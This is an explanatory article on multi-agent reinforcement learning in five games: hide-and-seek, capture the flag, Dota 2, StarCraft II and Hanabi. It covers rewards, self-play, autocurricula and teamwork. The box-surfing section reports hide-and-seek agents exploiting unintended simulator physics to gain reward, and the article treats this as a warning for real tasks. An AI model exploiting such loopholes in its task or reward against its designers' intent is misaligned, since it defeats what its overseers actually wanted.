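# Games as research environments for multi-agent AI: hide-and-seek, capture the flag, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Hanabi

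## What are these five environments, and why did researchers turn to games?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers trained AI programs to play five games with and against one another: hide-and-seek, capture the flag, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Hanabi. OpenAI, an American AI company, built its own hide-and-seek world and also used Dota 2, an online game for two teams of five. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used the strategy game StarCraft II and capture the flag, which it ran in a modified copy of the 1999 shooter Quake III Arena. A group at DeepMind and Google Brain, another Google laboratory, chose Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

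The best-known successes before these environments came mostly in two-player, turn-based games. Backgammon and chess programs had reached the level of the best human players in the 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in March 2016. Extra players, and teammates in particular, make learning harder because an agent's best action depends on how the other agents act, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge*. If the others are learning too, the best action keeps changing.

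### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In the systems discussed here, that rule is a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings change during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The policy uses the history because the current observation rarely contains everything the agent needs to know. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, does this on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, which comes to about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute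 match.

In reinforcement learning nobody tells the agent which action was right. The agent receives a reward, a number that the researchers have tied to events such as winning, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. OpenAI (2018), when it announced its Dota 2 system, translated this into game time: at γ = 0.998 a reward 46 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0.9997 the half-life is five minutes.

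An agent also needs opponents or teammates. In self-play, these are current or past copies of itself. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues note in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the hide-and-seek paper, that this means the opponent is always at a suitable level. Beginners play other beginners, and each improvement on one side makes the next game harder for the other. The capture-the-flag and StarCraft II projects expanded on this by training many different agents together.

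In all five games the agent has only partial observation, unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board. It can't see everything that matters, so it has to infer the rest or go and look. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, a "fog of war" covers every part of the map where a side has no units or buildings. In capture the flag, the agent sees only what is in front of it, from a first-person view.

### How the games work

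Hide-and-seek takes place in a simulated space with walls, rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders try to stay out of the line of sight of one to three seekers. Agents can move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent of it, which gives the hiders time to run away or move the boxes and ramps. After that, each hider receives +1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers receive the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

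In capture the flag, each team has a flag at its base. A player picks up the opponents' flag by touching it, and scores by carrying it back to their own flag, which must be in its place at that moment. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag. It returns to its base if a player from the team that owns it touches it first, but an attacker who reaches it first picks it up again. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) generated a new map for every game, so memorising one layout would not have helped.

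Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, places two teams of five in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Streams of weak computer-controlled creatures called creeps walk towards the enemy base, and heroes gather gold from them, buy items and grow stronger. A team wins by destroying the other side's central building, the ancient. OpenAI Five played a reduced version, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let one player control several units at once.

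Blizzard's StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races, which differ in their units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas to pay for buildings, technology and an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to researchers in *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). The paper describes the game as a multi-agent problem in two ways, because two players compete and the hundreds of units on each side have to work together. However, AlphaStar, the system that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues present in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, directs its whole army with a single policy, so there is no teamwork between agents on its side.

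Hanabi has no opponents at all: two to five players, each of whom sees everyone's cards except their own, work towards one shared score.

| Game | Year and developer of the AI work | Players per side | What the agent sees | Human data in training | Software | Main paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | 2019, OpenAI | 1 to 3 | Position, velocity and size of things in line of sight within a 135-degree cone; 30 range sensors | None | Purpose-built world in the MuJoCo physics simulator | Baker and colleagues |
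| Capture the flag | 2018, DeepMind | 2 in training | First-person picture of 84 × 84 pixels; game points | None | DeepMind Lab, a modified Quake III Arena | Jaderberg and colleagues |
| Dota 2 | 2018–2019, OpenAI | 5 | About 16,000 values describing heroes, other units, items and map | Only to vary which items heroes buy | Valve's current game | Berner and colleagues |
| StarCraft II | 2019, DeepMind | 1 | List of observable units and an overview map, with fuller detail inside a movable camera view | 971,000 replays of human games | Blizzard's current game | Vinyals and colleagues |
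| Hanabi | 2019, DeepMind and Google Brain | 2 to 5, all on one side | Partners' cards and what past hints have revealed | None for the learning agents | Hanabi Learning Environment, open-source code | Bard and colleagues |

The five environments differ in how well they fit the common description of this work as AI mastering commercial games. Hide-and-seek was never a commercial product. Capture the flag ran on DeepMind Lab, a platform that Beattie, Leibo and colleagues describe in *DeepMind Lab* (2016). They built it on ioquake3, a version of the Quake III engine that open-source enthusiasts maintain, so DeepMind could add its own maps and scoring. DeepMind also toned down the violence. Hanabi is a commercial game that won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize, in 2013, but Bard and colleagues wrote their own program for it in Python and C++ and released the code.

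Only the Dota 2 and StarCraft II projects used the current version of a vendor's game. OpenAI Five played in Valve's engine through an interface meant for writing bots, and OpenAI moved it to game version 7.21d eight days before its match with OG, the world champions. AlphaStar played humans on Battle.net, Blizzard's live online service, under balance patch 4.9.3. This gave both projects a huge pool of practised opponents, but another company could change the game at any time.

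### Shared and opposed interests

Games also differ in how the players' interests relate, which matters more than genre for questions about cooperation. Hanabi is fully cooperative because all players receive the same score. Hide-and-seek, capture the flag and Dota 2 are played between two teams. Teammates win or lose together, and one team's gain is the other's loss, a relation theorists call zero-sum. StarCraft II, played one against one, is also zero-sum but has no teammates.

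In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests only partly overlap. Two fishing crews on one lake, for example, both want the fish to last, but each wants the larger catch. None of the five games is mixed-motive in its final result. Dota 2 came closest, but only during training. OpenAI rewarded heroes for individual events such as gaining gold as well as for winning, and a setting called team spirit determined how much of that reward teammates shared. At low settings, the five allies had partly separate interests. The extra rewards could also have made the two teams' interests less opposed, since both sides can collect gold without fighting each other. OpenAI prevented this by subtracting the other team's average reward from each hero's own.

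The distinction has mathematical consequences. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that has found any equilibrium policy is guaranteed an expected result no lower than a known value, however the opponent plays. Bard and colleagues point out that Hanabi has no such guarantee, because a policy's value depends critically on the partners' policies. Two well-coordinated teams may resemble two players closely enough for the guarantee to make sense, but it then applies to the team as a whole and does not cover a member who has to play with unfamiliar teammates.

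### Elo and TrueSkill ratings

A win rate means little without knowing who the opponents were. Rating systems deal with this by giving each player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. The oldest in common use is Elo, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959. In the form that Jaderberg and colleagues use, a player or team with a lead of D points wins with probability

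P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A side has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about 80 per cent when it leads by 240 points. For capture the flag, the researchers assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If two agents are each rated 120 points above both of their opponents, their team leads by 240 points and should win about four games in five.

TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe in *TrueSkill*, is Microsoft's generalisation of Elo for its Xbox Live service. It stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A player's performance in each game follows a bell curve centred on their skill, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. The higher total wins unless the two are close enough for a draw. In the Dota 2 work, a gap of about 8.3 TrueSkill points corresponds to an 80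 per cent win rate, and a gap of 10 points to about 85 per cent. Each extra point adds less as the gap widens, and the win rate for twice the 8.3-point gap works out at roughly 95 per cent. Berner and colleagues set random play at 0. On that scale, a simple scripted bot that could defeat beginners scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

A lead of 8.3 on one scale and a lead of 240 on the other thus describe the same superiority, and ratings from different games cannot be compared directly. A single number per player also cannot represent strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and StarCraft II has many of these. The assumption that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills is doubtful too. When Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on the shooter Halo 2, it was better than Elo at identifying evenly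 matched games in free-for-all and one-against-one play, but not in small-team play. They suspected the additive rule, because most of the small-team games were capture the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues, again including Graepel, later applied the same rule to capture the flag, but they also counted flags and games won, so their findings do not depend on the ratings alone.

### The researchers' reasons

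Vinyals and colleagues gave the fullest list of reasons in their 2017 paper on StarCraft II as a research environment. Success in a game is easy to measure. Games produce streams of data that suit neural networks. Other people designed them to be difficult, so researchers cannot tune the task to suit their algorithms. A game runs the same way in every laboratory, so results can be compared, and some games have a pool of keen human players to measure agents against. A game is also a simulation, so researchers can control it precisely and run many copies at once.

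The last of these reasons probably mattered most in practice. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 against itself every day. In 2016, Beattie and colleagues had compared virtual worlds with robots. They argued that time passes too slowly in the physical world and the hardware is expensive, while a detailed enough virtual world keeps some of the physical richness and runs as fast as the software allows.

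The argument that a game's difficulty comes from outside the research team does not fit all five environments equally well. OpenAI's team designed the hide-and-seek world and revised it during the project, and there were no human experts to test the agents against. Baker and colleagues built it because they thought that what agents learn in Dota or StarCraft is abstract and remote from the physical world, and they doubted that researchers could keep specifying ever more complex tasks by hand. Competition in a world of solid objects might supply those tasks instead, and agents might learn skills that people recognise as useful.

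OpenAI argued that complex video games such as Dota 2 begin to capture the messiness and continuity of the real world, which chess and Go do not. It hoped that systems able to master such games would be general enough to use elsewhere, and said it would ultimately judge the project by its application to real tasks. According to Synced (2018), a technology news site, the researchers looked through the games on Twitch, a streaming site, and Steam, an online shop, and chose Dota 2, which could run on Linux and had an interface for programs. Synced also remarked that beating humans is a convincing way for AI researchers to make their mark, a motive that is absent from the technical papers.

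StarCraft II appealed to researchers because it was hard, and a benchmark is useful for as long as current methods fail at it. Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2017 that even amateurs could defeat the best existing bots, and their own first learning agents made no significant progress on the full game. The later AlphaStar paper also mentions longer-term applications in personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots, which likewise have to act in real time on incomplete information.

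Only the Hanabi group chose its game chiefly to study cooperation. Bard and colleagues wanted a task that depends on theory of mind, the human habit of explaining what others do by what they believe and intend. Human beginners show it in their first game, when they take a hint about a card as a suggestion to play it and not merely as a fact about it. Hanabi also takes little compute to simulate, about a tenth of a millisecond per turn on an ordinary processor. The group's ultimate goal was an agent that could play well with unfamiliar partners, including people.

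## How did competition at hide-and-seek lead agents to use tools?

The hide-and-seek reward depends only on who can see whom, but the agents that Baker and colleagues trained learned to build shelters out of boxes, to climb into shelters with ramps, and to put the ramps out of the other team's reach. The researchers attribute this to competition. Whenever one team improved, the other team's old behaviour stopped working, and that team had to find a new strategy.

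### The idea of an autocurriculum

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had named this process six months earlier, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They defined an autocurriculum as a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. Their starting point was that researchers who want cleverer agents have to keep building harder environments, which is slow. They call this the "problem problem" and illustrate it with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player tries to surround territory with black stones on an empty board. The best solution is to line the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns this into ordinary Go, which has kept millions of people occupied for millennia.

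Competition also changes how an agent explores. Ordinarily, a reinforcement learning agent must sometimes try actions that look worse than its current best option, or it will never find a better one. When its opponent is also learning, the agent can always choose the action that looks best and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because changes in the opponent's behaviour change which action looks best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

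Competition may not keep producing new challenges forever. In a game like rock, paper, scissors, learners can face the same few problems repeatedly. This can also happen in richer games if agents forget how to beat old strategies. Where only a few strategies exist, Leibo and colleagues expect play to approach an equilibrium, at which point new challenges stop appearing.

### How the agents trained

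Each game takes place in a new random layout. Every agent has its own memory and acts on its own observations, but they all share the same network parameters, so what one learns is available to the rest. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the same six stages appeared, but after more games.

The agents learn through proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that OpenAI also used for Dota 2. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and other actions less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. A second network, called the value function, provides the expectation by estimating how much reward is still to come. If it predicts 20 for the rest of the game and a hider collects 35, the surplus of 15 counts in favour of the actions the hider took.

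The policy receives only what the agent can observe, but the value function receives the whole state of the game, including objects and agents behind walls. OpenAI calls this privileged information, and it is available only during training. A hider behind a box receives −1 if a seeker spots its teammate at the other end of the room, and the penalty looks random from the hider's own observations. A value function that receives everyone's position can account for this. When Baker and colleagues limited the value function to the agent's own observations, training never got beyond the stage at which seekers use ramps.

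### Six stages of strategy

Early in training, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away. Running is a poor defence, because the whole hiding team loses a point at every step in which any seeker can see any hider. After about 25 million games, the hiders begin to build shelters. In the 96 steps before the seekers can move, they push boxes together or against walls, lock them in place and stay inside.

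Once the hiders are inside a closed shelter, the seekers receive a reward of −1 at every remaining step, however well they chase. They score higher only in games where one of them gets over a wall. After another 75 million games, they have learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, run up it and jump in.

The hiders learned to respond after only about 10 million more games, perhaps because they already knew how to move and lock objects. They took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building a shelter. Baker and colleagues first thought this would be the final stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

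This defence held for about 270 million games. The seekers couldn't move a ramp that the hiders had locked, but they could still climb it. After about 380 million games in total, they learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, walk up the ramp onto the box and ride the box across the floor to the shelter. This is called box surfing. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could move, so the seekers had nothing to ride. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) puts the whole progression at 115 billion steps, or about 480 million games.

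### What the progression depended on

The scale of training affected whether agents learned ramp defence. The batch size is the amount of experience used for each update of the network, which Baker and colleagues measured in chunks of ten consecutive steps. With their default of 64,000 chunks, agents reached ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours. Batches of 32,000 or more all needed a similar number of games, though larger batches took much less time. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, agents never reached ramp defence in the games allotted. A laboratory with a smaller budget could therefore have run the same experiment and concluded that competition leads agents to build forts but do little more.

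The agents found the strategies themselves, but the researchers had a lot of influence over which ones they could find. When the researchers randomised the training worlds less, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes settled for the simpler strategy of running away with a box as a movable shield. Training needed far more games when the researchers lowered the minimum number of long boxes, or when each agent had its own locks instead of locks that the whole team could open.

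Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to use objects without opponents. They used intrinsic motivation, often called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching something new. In the simplest version, the program counts how often the agent has been in each state and gives larger rewards for rarer states. The researchers have to decide what counts as a state. When they counted only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent had to move boxes to get a reward, and it did. When they counted everything that a hide-and-seek agent observes, the agents could reach new states in many easier ways, and they interacted much less with the boxes. OpenAI describes these agents' movement of objects as "seemingly undirected".

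This is good evidence that novelty alone does not lead agents to build shelters in this world. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's broader conclusion that competition will be the more scalable way to produce skills relevant to humans, because much of that relevance came from the researchers' decisions to fill the world with boxes, ramps and locks and to reward agents for staying out of sight. The hide-and-seek agents had mixed results on five transfer tests that required similar skills for other purposes.

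### Did the hiders divide the work?

Baker and colleagues present the hiders' building as a case of division of labour. By their figures, teams of two hiders lock 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three lock 36 per cent more. Output per hider therefore falls to about 63 per cent of a lone hider's in a team of two, and about 45 per cent in a team of three.

That fall does not rule out division of labour. The world contains only three to nine boxes, a shelter needs only some of them, and a team gains little by locking more once it has closed every gap. Three hiders might therefore share the work perfectly and still lock few extra boxes.

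But the rise in the total is also weak evidence of coordination. Suppose that a hider working alone locks three-quarters of the boxes, and that each hider in a team does the same, picking boxes at random and ignoring the others. Two hiders would then lock 15/16 of the boxes, 25 per cent more than one hider, and three would lock 63/64, 31 per cent more than one. The three-quarters figure is an assumption, but it gives increases close to the measured ones without any coordination.

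A better test would look at which hider locks which box and whether hiders avoid going for the same one. Another would replace a teammate with an agent that ignores its partners and measure how much worse the team does. The strongest evidence on the role of teamwork is that all six stages also appeared when Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker. Teammates may make building faster, but none of the tool use depends on having one. Any coordination in the larger teams was also mostly between copies of the same network, which is much easier than coordinating with an unfamiliar partner.

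### Box surfing: invention or error?

Box surfing is possible because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent has grabbed the box it is standing on, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because the push that sends the person forward sends the crate backward.

Some hiders also fled the play area behind boxes, which the penalty for leaving is meant to discourage. Seekers found that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub, a technology site.

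OpenAI's team described these behaviours both as strategies and as exploits of the environment. In its web account, the team presents six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported", and then warns that agents often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. In the paper, the team counts box surfing as the fifth stage of the progression, but the closing discussion also lists it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the design. The team calls there for research into environments that don't allow such behaviours.

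Riding a box can reasonably be called an invention. Nobody showed the seekers how to do it, and it takes several steps in the right order, most of which bring no reward by themselves. An agent also cannot distinguish an intended rule from a programmer's oversight, so in its world riding a box is as legitimate as climbing a ramp.

However, Baker and colleagues built a physical world because they wanted agents to learn skills that would make sense outside it, and box surfing would not. By that standard, the count of six stages is too high. Without surfing, the seekers have no way to counter the locked ramps, and the hiders have no reason to lock their spare boxes. The last two stages therefore both drop out, leaving four, which is where the researchers had first expected the progression to end. Box surfing is still fair evidence that trial and error at this scale finds things its designers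 missed, which is both an achievement and a warning for anyone who wants to use such training on a real task.

### Replications, and growth beyond six stages

Other groups have reproduced the earlier stages, usually in simpler worlds. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a single room with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Their agents progressed from chasing to fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. The replication is not fully independent, since Yi Wu also worked on the original project, but it used a new training method that needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play.

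The method often restarts a game from a situation the agents have already visited, and it is more likely to choose situations where the value estimates are changing quickly or differ from one another. A hider that starts inside the room, near the box, is much more likely to discover how to build a fort. To explain why this speeds up learning, Chen and colleagues use a game of n rounds of rock, paper, scissors, in which the first player earns a reward only by winning every round. Random play succeeds once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 when n is 10, so the number of games an ordinary learner needs grows at that rate. If a learner masters the last round first and works backwards, the number grows only in proportion to n.

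In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, by Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), the agents learned only to chase and to build forts. They could fly, so they had no use for ramps. The forts are much less surprising than the original ones because the researchers rewarded hiders directly for closing doors and windows, and trained them on four prepared levels of difficulty. The researchers also confuse games with steps when they claim to have cut the training needed for shelters from 25 million steps to 2.3 million. The original figure was 25 million games of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps, and the two tasks are too different to compare.

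Computing time is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. Shacklett and colleagues rebuilt hide-and-seek to run at 1.9 million steps a second on a single graphics card, about 270 times as fast as OpenAI's published code on a 32-thread processor. They estimate that the full progression would take about a day and a half, with the first forts and ramps appearing in under four hours. They based these estimates on the simulator's speed and some preliminary training, not on a complete run.

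*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS group, instead started with a model already trained on a vast amount of existing material. One hider prepared the scene, then handed over to one seeker. Each saw only generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each added lessons to a written playbook for the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within 50 games).

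The report sets these numbers beside the 25 million and 100 million games of 2019, but rightly warns against using the ratio to compare efficiency. The 2019 agents started from random networks, while a pretrained model already knows something about what ramps are for. It may even have read about the famous original experiment. The pretrained agents still had to learn to carry out such a plan from images alone. In one game, a seeker's first leap fell short, and it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

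None of these projects reports a strategy beyond the original six. Shacklett and colleagues mention "seven phases", but they mean the progression in Baker and colleagues' paper, which has six. Baker and colleagues suggested that self-play with simple rules could lead to open-ended growth in a sufficiently complex world, but they called their own world's strategy space "inherently bounded" and thought it unlikely to go past six stages. Once the hiders have locked everything, the seekers have no objects left to use. In Chen and colleagues' smaller version, the equilibrium is known and training converges to it, so the growth ends.

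The researchers could add objects or change the rules, and Baker and colleagues tried variants, including games with food. Agents learned to use tools in these as well, and in one case hiders trapped the seekers. But this requires people to design new problems by hand again, which an autocurriculum was supposed to make unnecessary. Go and chess are more encouraging, because Leibo and colleagues observe that self-play seems to keep producing new strategies in these games under fixed rules. They attribute this to the very large number of possible strategies.

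*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) still describes multi-agent autocurricula as a scalable way to explore a large strategy space. In some recent work, a separate program chooses the training problems instead of leaving opponents to create them. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, trained teams on small StarCraft battles and showed recordings to a model that can interpret video, which then recommended the next battle. In one case the team had won no games, but the recording showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last enemy. The model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent. Scores alone would have given little reason to continue with that battle. The model chose from a fixed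 list of battles, so the method improves the selection of existing problems but does not create new ones.

Agents might need more than an endless supply of problems. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) objects that autocurricula produce a sequence of ever more complex behaviours, without a minimal set of basic skills and rules from which an agent could generate the rest. The hide-and-seek agents fit that description fairly well. They could place a box precisely when building a shelter, but OpenAI found that they could not readily use that skill in other contexts.

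## How did separately trained agents learn to play capture the flag as a team?

The hide-and-seek agents shared one network, so a hider's teammate was usually a copy of itself. For capture the flag, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents side by side, each with its own network, and drew the four players of every two-against-two game from this population. They wanted the agents to be able to play with any teammate, which is known as ad hoc team play. The agents could not send each other messages, and each chose its actions based on its own view of a map that changed from game to game.

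DeepMind called the full system the For The Win (FTW) agent. Fifteen times a second, it picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Each agent trained for about 450,000 five-minute games, or a little over four years of play.

### Why winning was too sparse a reward

The obvious reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Agents trained on this alone, against copies of themselves, ended up playing little better than random. Each of the four players makes 4,500 decisions in a game, and the agents could learn almost nothing from the final result about which ones mattered.

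Discounting makes this worse. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.99, so a reward loses half its value with every 69 steps of delay, which is less than five seconds. At the start of a game, the final result is worth 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰ of its full value, about 2 parts in 10²⁰. A factor closer to 1 would preserve more of that value, but the agent would still have to work out which actions had led to the result.

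The usual remedy is reward shaping, and Quake's existing points system can supply the extra rewards. A player gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying the flag, and 1 for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. But a player who collects the most points doesn't necessarily win the most games. For example, the system deducts nothing when the opponents capture a flag, so it gives players little reason to defend.

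### Two levels of learning

Jaderberg and colleagues let the population find better rewards. They listed 13 game events, including those above, and gave each agent its own table of weights saying how much each event was worth to it. If ρₜ is the event at step t and w is the agent's table, the inner level of learning maximises

J_inner = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

This is ordinary reinforcement learning on the agent's own reward. The outer level maximises

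J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

by changing w, along with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. Suppose that two agents differ only in how heavily they penalise an opponent's capture. Each learns to play well by its own standard. If the one with the heavier penalty wins more matches, its weights will tend to spread through the population.

Networks, reward weights and settings spread between agents through population-based training. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another from the population, using their Elo ratings to estimate the chance that two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. If that chance is low enough, the first agent copies the second's network, reward weights and settings. Each copied reward weight or setting then has a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent, and the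 agent trains for 1,000 games before it can change again. The paper gives the threshold as a win probability of "less than 70%", but taken literally, that would make evenly matched agents copy each other. Presumably an agent copied a rival that would beat it at least 70 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 Elo points per player.

The reward is only partly learned. The researchers chose the 13 events and decided in advance which were good and which were bad. Every weight began as +1 or −1 multiplied by a random number between 0.1 and 10, and changes of 20 per cent can never reverse its sign. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper's publication in *Science*, wrote that the agents learned "all from a single reinforcement signal per match". That describes the outer level, but the inner level depended on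 considerable human knowledge of the game.

Within these limits, agents had a large reward early in training for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured the flag both doubled.

Matchmaking also helped to keep the games useful for learning by favouring close ones, because the agents' play can change the result of a close game but not of a hopeless mismatch. For each game, the program picked one agent at random and then chose three others, favouring those with a similar rating. It gave about seven times as much weight to an agent with an even chance of beating the first as to one with a 17 or 83 per cent chance. It then split the four into teams at random.

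### Fast and slow memory

An FTW agent sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember the rest. It does this with two recurrent layers, which are networks that carry a summary of the past from one step to the next. The fast layer updates at every step, while the slow layer updates once every 5 to 19 steps, or roughly every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The outer level of learning also adjusts this interval.

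The agent's action depends on a set of internal variables, z. At each update, the slow layer produces a probability distribution P over the values it expects z to take until its next update. The fast layer takes in the newest picture and produces its own distribution, Q. Training then maximises

E[R] − D_KL(Q ‖ P)

where R is the discounted reward still to come and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. Departing from the slow layer's expectation therefore has a cost. An opponent stepping out of a doorway may justify it, but a small change in the view usually won't, so the agent tends to keep to a course of action for longer.

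FTW also has an external memory, where it stores information to read later. On indoor maps, once an agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly read memories it had stored at those entrances.

### What each part contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues compared FTW with simpler versions. According to DeepMind's 2019 account, FTW overtook the average human participant after about 100,000 games and strong participants, the top fifth, after about 180,000. It finished with an Elo rating of nearly 1600. Agents trained by self-play on Quake's own points levelled off below the strong humans, and agents trained by self-play on only the win signal stayed near a random player's rating of about 500.

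The researchers also tested how well the agents worked together in a game they called fetch, which is capture the flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent simply collect as many flags as they can. None of the agents in this table had trained on fetch:

| Version | Training partners | Reward | Recurrent layers | Flags per game of fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with shaped reward | Copies of itself | Quake's points | One | 9 |
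| Population with shaped reward | 30 agents | Quake's points | One | 14 |
| FTW without the slow layer | 30 agents | Evolved | One | 23 |
| Full FTW | 30 agents | Evolved | Fast and slow | 37 |

Quake's scripted bots collected 14, and an FTW agent that had trained only on fetch collected 44. Evolved rewards and the two-speed memory each made a large difference.

The benefit of the population is harder to interpret, because moving from self-play to a population changes several things at once. Jaderberg and colleagues argue that a variety of teammates and opponents stabilises learning. But population-based training also tunes the agents' settings and replaces unlucky runs with copies of lucky ones. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found that this replacement can greatly improve results even without tuning. *Continual Reinforcement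 Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), which studies single agents that learn one task after another, likewise reports that diversity does not explain the advantage of population-based training. On six of eleven tasks, population-based training had the least varied population of the three population methods. This doesn't refute DeepMind's explanation, because partners matter more in a team game, but the capture-the-flag comparison can't confirm it either. A better control would keep the copying and tuning but have each agent play only with copies of itself.

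### Defending, following and waiting

To find out how the agents played, the researchers cut recorded games into two-second pieces and described each one by facts such as who was in sight and where the flags were. A program then sorted the pieces into 32 groups of similar behaviour. Some groups matched tactics familiar to human players, such as defending the home base, following a teammate, and waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear.

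The agents learned to wait in the enemy base early on. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The agents defended their own base more towards the end, when the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag also rose. Their mix of behaviours was closest to that of human players after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. Further training made them stronger but less like human players.

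The researchers also looked for knowledge of the game inside the network. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each about five moments from the recent past to the near future, for a total of 200 facts. For each fact they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the state of the agent's recurrent layers. They scored the probes on a scale where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 per cent for FTW and 70 per cent for the self-play agent.

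Facts about the agent's own base could be read from its neurons first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later. Single neurons eventually represented some of these facts, including one that was active only when the teammate was carrying the flag. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread across many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron was enough to identify it. The agents were not trained to represent any of these facts.

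### Was it teamwork or habit?

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times when the paper came out in *Science* that the agents were not really collaborating (*DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too*, 2019). They responded to events in the game and did not exchange messages as human players do. Jaderberg declined to define teamwork, but pointed to the agent waiting in the opponents' base, which he said "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates."

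Riedl's standard seems too strict, since two people can carry a sofa downstairs together without speaking. A more useful test is whether an agent would act differently if its teammate did. It is unclear whether waiting in the enemy base passes this test. The waiting agent benefits from having a teammate, because the flag reappears there when the teammate captures it. But an agent that always went to the enemy base when it wasn't carrying a flag would benefit in the same way, even if it ignored its teammate.

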